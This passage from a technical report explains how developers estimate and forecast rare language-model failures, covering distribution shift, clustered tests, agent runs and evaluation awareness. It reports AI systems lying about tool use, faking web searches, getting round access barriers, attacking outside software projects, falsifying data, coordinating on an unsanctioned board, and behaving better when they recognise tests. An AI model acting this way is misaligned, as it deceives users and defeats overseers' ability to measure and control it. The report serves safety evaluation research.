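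The argument holds only if the estimate stays accurate while training lowers it. In the earlier example with two independent parts, training might halve how often each part is extreme, which would cut the estimate from 10⁻⁸ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. If training also made the parts extreme together in 10 per cent of cases, the true rate would rise to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. Neither Wu and Hilton nor Parulekar and Liu trained a model on such an estimate, so their results do not show how often this would happen.

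The 2024 results also gave the idea little support. In the forum thread *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, someone who worked on the Center's research agenda called them a negative result for that agenda, because the method it inspired did worse than the baseline. They added that these were only first experiments and not conclusive.

A developer would also need a judge that can label any output as catastrophic or not. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) concedes that a model more capable than its judge could learn to fool it. A better estimate of how often the judge labels an output catastrophic would not solve that problem.

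### Estimates without any samples

According to a summary of Hilton's 2025 talk *Low probability estimation*, the Center turned from language models to simpler networks after the 2024 study. It aims to estimate a network's average output from the structure of the network's weights. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability that all three hold is 10⁻¹⁸. A tester could estimate this probability with about three million samples, whereas direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸.

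The Center conjectures that such methods can always at least match random sampling. In its "matching sampling principle", an algorithm takes the weights and a short explanation of their structure and estimates the average output as accurately as sampling would in the same time. The explanation is short only in a relative sense, since it may be as large as the network, and people may not be able to read it. The Center hopes to construct it during training, using about as much computation as the training itself.

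The main result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a basic network in which each unit applies a fixed function to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. The study used random weights and drew the inputs from a normal distribution.

The algorithm tracks the cumulants of each layer's activations, which are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution, and never runs the network on an input. The first cumulants are the means, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a normal distribution. The algorithm starts from the known cumulants of the input and approximates how each layer changes them, until it reaches the mean of the output. This works well in wide random networks because different units are only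 weakly correlated, with typical covariances that shrink as 1/√n for width n. The higher cumulants correct for much of the remaining dependence, which Quadratic Logit Decomposition ignores.

In networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

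To test their algorithm on rare events, Wu and colleagues changed the last step of four-layer networks so that it gave 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, the algorithm had a typical error below 30 per cent for probabilities around 2 × 10⁻⁶. It beat every other method they tried for probabilities down to about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

They also trained a small network on the estimate itself to imitate a random network twice as wide. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the method's accuracy guarantees cover only random weights and training makes the weights less random.

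Language models are much further from this setting. Their weights come from long training, and their prompts come from people instead of a known formula. Wu and colleagues list both trained networks and inputs without a formula as open problems, and expect an estimate for a trained network to need a record of its training. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* presents trained models of 8 to 1,408 parameters as difficult test cases for fully explaining a network. Llama-3.1-8B has nearly six million times as many parameters as the largest of them.

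Researchers also disagree about what an explanation should cover. David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Center, argues in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that some features of a network cannot and should not be explained, so it is unclear which regularities an explanation has to account for. A researcher who had returned to the Center replied in 2026 that the Center now has clearer and more falsifiable answers to most such questions, and that its approach should therefore succeed or fail sooner.

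## Carrying an estimate from test prompts to deployment

Using a test to predict failures after release requires assuming that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that failures are independent. The tail forecasts described earlier assume a shared distribution outright. Anthropic's researchers note that prompts from a beta test would only partly justify this assumption, because usage changes over time.

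### When the prompts change

Write D for the distribution of test prompts, D′ for the distribution in deployment and r′ for the failure rate in deployment. If each prompt has the same p(x) in both settings, then

r′ = Σ D′(x) · p(x) = Σ [D′(x) / D(x)] · D(x) · p(x)

If no prompt is more than M times as likely in deployment as in the test, the ratio in brackets never exceeds M, and so

r′ ≤ M · r

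A test rate of 10⁻⁸ with M = one million therefore allows a deployment rate of up to 1 per cent. The rate reaches this limit if all the prompts that fail become M times as common. For example, a prompt that always causes a failure might make up one in 100 million test prompts but one in 100 prompts after release.

A clean test gives only an upper bound on r. By the 3/N rule, 10,000 clean trials bound r at 0.03 per cent, so if M = 100 the deployment rate could be as high as 3 per cent. If M is above about 3,300, the bound exceeds 100 per cent and the test places no limit on the deployment rate.

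Nobody can estimate M by counting individual prompts, because long prompts almost never recur. Testers can instead group prompts, for example by language or topic, and compare each group's share of the test with its share of deployment, but they must then assume that each group's failure rate is the same in both.

A finite M may not exist. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that without an assumption linking the two distributions, a test that finds no failures places no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment. All the failures could come from prompts that the test almost never includes and that users send almost all the time. Kaur also compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 messages from real users. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' messages. This shows that the benchmarks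 don't represent ordinary use, but their prompts could still resemble those of real attackers.

A finite M is especially unlikely when people choose their prompts adaptively. An attacker reads each refusal, rewrites the request and keeps whatever works, so D′ depends on the model's answers and shifts towards prompts with a high p(x). If the test prompts come from a fixed list, a jailbreak invented later has D(x) = 0, and the ratio is infinite. If another model writes the test prompts, D(x) may be positive but so small that M is too large to be useful.

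A weaker bound still holds. Let δ be the share of deployment prompts that are more than M times as likely as in the test. Since p(x) cannot exceed 1,

r′ ≤ M · r + δ

With r = 10⁻⁸, M = 100 and one unforeseen jailbreak in every 10,000 deployment prompts (δ = 10⁻⁴), the limit is about 10⁻⁴. Nearly all of it comes from δ, so a more precise estimate of r would barely help.

Fixed lists of attacks also depend on the models that the attackers were trying to break. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set of jailbreaks that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra refused these prompts more often than the earlier models did, as OpenAI expected. Attackers who target Astra will send different prompts, so the results on the fixed set may overstate its advantage. OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that adapt to its answers, and it again did better than earlier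 models.

Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, because each attempt depends on the last. Five independent campaigns without a success therefore give a 95 per cent upper bound of 45 per cent on a campaign's chance of success. These failures can still be strong evidence of safety if campaigns succeed much more often against unsafe models than against safe ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones, so one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If it succeeded against 85 per cent of safe models, one failure would divide the odds by only 1.5.

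### Replaying earlier conversations

Developers can bring D closer to D′ by testing on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. They pick random user messages from conversations with an earlier model, delete everything after each message, and have the new model write the next reply. A GPT-5 grader checks these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and, after release, checks replies from real use in the same way.

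The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and it excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files, so even this D covers only part of the service.

The main forecast was for GPT-5.4 and used conversations with GPT-5.2. The researchers finalized the forecast after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the outcomes. The table shows failures per 100,000 replies for five of the 20 categories. "Calculator hacking" means using the browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search the web.

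| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Across 60 combinations of category and model, the forecast and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than it looks, because some categories are always far more common than others. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the paper's figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

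The simulation was closer than GPT-5.2's old rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on the overall score that the researchers had chosen in advance. It was more useful for large changes, and was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For disallowed content, it correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 such changes over three releases, compared with seven for a benchmark of prompts that had previously provoked failures.

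The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment. This removed the change in prompts, so any remaining error came from differences between the simulation and the live service. These differences caused most of the largest errors, and without them the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about 2.5. For this release, assuming that p(x) stays the same therefore caused more error than assuming that D does. The researchers suspect their software for sampling replies differed from the live service, and say they have since fixed this.

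Forecasts based on older prompts were less accurate, but not useless. With WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Both figures describe ordinary use, and the researchers warn against assuming similar accuracy when a model gains major new abilities or tools.

The method samples directly, so its estimates are less precise for rare failures, as Eshra and colleagues note. The forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 for extremism amounts to two or three replies in about 200,000 conversations. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no examples of it.

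The researchers also searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. With 95 per cent confidence, this result rules out only kinds with a rate above 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. This bound assumes that there were at most ten new kinds and that the search catches any kind that appears at least ten times. At 2.6 billion messages a day, the earlier figure for ChatGPT, misbehaviour at that rate would occur about 75,000 times a day. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky conversations more often and correcting the estimate for the change, which is a form of importance sampling over prompts.

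### Tests that fail together

Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, and these prompts tend to fail together. Let m be the number of prompts per template. Let ρ be the within-template correlation, which is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between templates. The design effect is

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of the average. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives an effective sample size.

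Suppose 10,000 tests come from 100 templates with 100 prompts each, and the within-template correlation is 0.5. The design effect is 50.5, so the tests give about as much information as 198 independent ones. If none of them fails, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.5 per cent, compared with 0.03 per cent for 10,000 independent tests.

Repeated samples from one prompt have the same problem. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models name in their answers, the correlation between outputs to the same prompt was 0.258. With 20 outputs per prompt, 2,400 outputs provided only as much information as 407 independent ones.

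Kaur warns that using an effective sample size in this way is a rough approximation. The design effect describes variance, but the bound depends on the chance of seeing no failures. Two sets of templates can have the same correlation but very different chances of producing no failures, as the table shows for the 10,000 tests.

| How failures are spread over the templates | Correlation | Upper bound after no failures |
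|---|---|---|
| Equally, and independently | 0 | 0.03% |
| Half occur at random on any template, half on templates that always fail | 0.5 | 0.06% |
| Failure rates of templates follow a Beta distribution | 0.5 | 0.58% |
| A few templates fail half the time, the rest never | 0.5 | 1.5% |
| A few templates always fail, the rest never | 1 | 3% |

For a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size gives the most cautious of the three bounds, and no other pattern with that correlation gives a higher one. Kaur recommends the beta-binomial model (the Beta row), which gives a bound lower by a factor of about 2.6.

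A test without failures can't show which row applies. It can't provide an estimate of ρ either, because there are no failures to correlate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that allow for groups of related questions, but when every score is the same, its formula gives a standard error of zero. Testers therefore have to estimate ρ from an earlier model's failures or from a more common related behaviour.

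Published results do not always include enough detail to make the correction. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced harmful replies, with five replies sampled per prompt. The card gives the share of harmful replies for only one of those four prompts, about half, so the overall rate per reply could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.1 per cent.

Failures can also spread between copies of a model after release. Suppose that each of 1,000 agents has a 10⁻⁴ probability of starting some kind of misbehaviour. If the agents work separately, the expected number that misbehave is 0.1. If they exchange messages, and half of them join in whenever one starts, the expected number is about 48. The number rises because one agent's output becomes part of another's prompt, which changes D; correlation alone would leave it unchanged. OpenAI agents attacking Hugging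 Face, a platform for sharing AI models, coordinated over several days on an unsanctioned message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### Long runs of an agent

An agent that writes software or browses the web may take thousands of steps in one run. If every step fails with probability p, given that no earlier step has failed, the chance of at least one failure in T steps is

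1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

At p = 10⁻⁴, this is 9.5 per cent for 1,000 steps and 63 per cent for 10,000.

The formula requires the same p in every run. If p varies between runs, as it does between prompts, fewer runs contain a failure than the formula gives for the average p.

The formula also requires the same p at every step of a run. If p changes, the exact chance of a failure is

1 − (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂) · … · (1 − p_T)

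where each factor is conditional on the earlier steps having gone well. Suppose an agent fails with probability 10⁻⁵ per step until it meets an obstacle, and with probability 1 per cent per step afterwards. At each step it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting the obstacle. In tests of ten steps, only 0.055 per cent of runs would fail. Extending that rate to 1,000 steps with the simple formula gives about 5 per cent, but the true figure is about 60 per cent.

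OpenAI tested agents on workplace tasks that began just after the agent had met a barrier, such as an access error. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra tried to get round the barrier in 19 per cent of runs, compared with 64 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of these situations had low stakes. Because every run began at a barrier, a forecast for deployment would also require an estimate of how often agents meet barriers in real work.

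Replaying an agent's run is harder than replaying a chat, because the result of each step depends on files and services outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the results of tool calls. They gave it the original run, a copy of the code from the time of that run, examples of earlier tool results and read-only access to network services. With these aids, a judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected if the two were indistinguishable. Without them, the figure was 11.6 per cent. The comparison covered only the final turn of each run, so it does not show whether a simulation stays realistic over many turns.

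### Models that recognise tests

When a prompt contains a sign that the conversation is a test, that sign changes the weights in a mixture of latent components, as any other evidence would. An exam-style question might, for example, favour a component that behaves well in graded settings. Most deployment prompts lack such a cue, so the same request can have a different p(x) in deployment.

Suppose a model classifies 99 per cent of test prompts and 5 per cent of real prompts as tests. It never fails on prompts it classifies as tests, and it fails 1 per cent of the time on the rest. Its failure rate is then 0.01 per cent in the test and 0.95 per cent in deployment. Prompts that the model classifies as real are 95 times as common in deployment as in the test, so the deployment failure rate reaches the density-ratio bound with M = 95. If the model classified every test prompt as a test, no finite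 M would exist.

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of transcripts from several kinds of conventional evaluation as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The model can therefore recognise these tests when asked, but it may not consider the question while doing a task. In evaluations of scheming and of gaming a score, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that it was in an alignment test in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of runs, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. For replayed conversations, the paper's three measures of awareness were all within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

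Later results with coding agents were less reassuring. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of runs and Sol's in 2.8 per cent, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original runs, which came from several models. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, 53 per cent fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had shown awareness, the reduction was about 57 per cent. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's lower rate, but unstated awareness still could. The same system card reports that Astra has more control over what its written reasoning contains.

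Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse if it concludes that its actions have no real consequences. In simulated security exercises by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 runs when they explicitly ruled it out. Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a simulation, but the institute does not yet know how much this influenced its actions. A direct test would keep the request the same and vary only the cue that the situation is a test. OpenAI instead has a monitor judge from the written reasoning whether awareness of the test affected the behaviour, and acknowledges that this does not establish cause.

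Without such an experiment, a tester can still calculate an upper limit on the failure rate in runs the model does not recognise as tests. If the observed failure rate is r and the model recognises a share a of the runs, its failure rate in the others is at most r / (1 − a), the rate if all the failures occurred in those runs. In a test by Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 per cent. Across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. If its reasoning showed awareness in half the runs of this test, and it wrote down every such suspicion, its failure rate in the other runs was at most 0.34 per cent. If it actually recognised 99 per cent of the runs, the limit would be 17 per cent. Because awareness was high and Apollo had little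 time for testing, it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.
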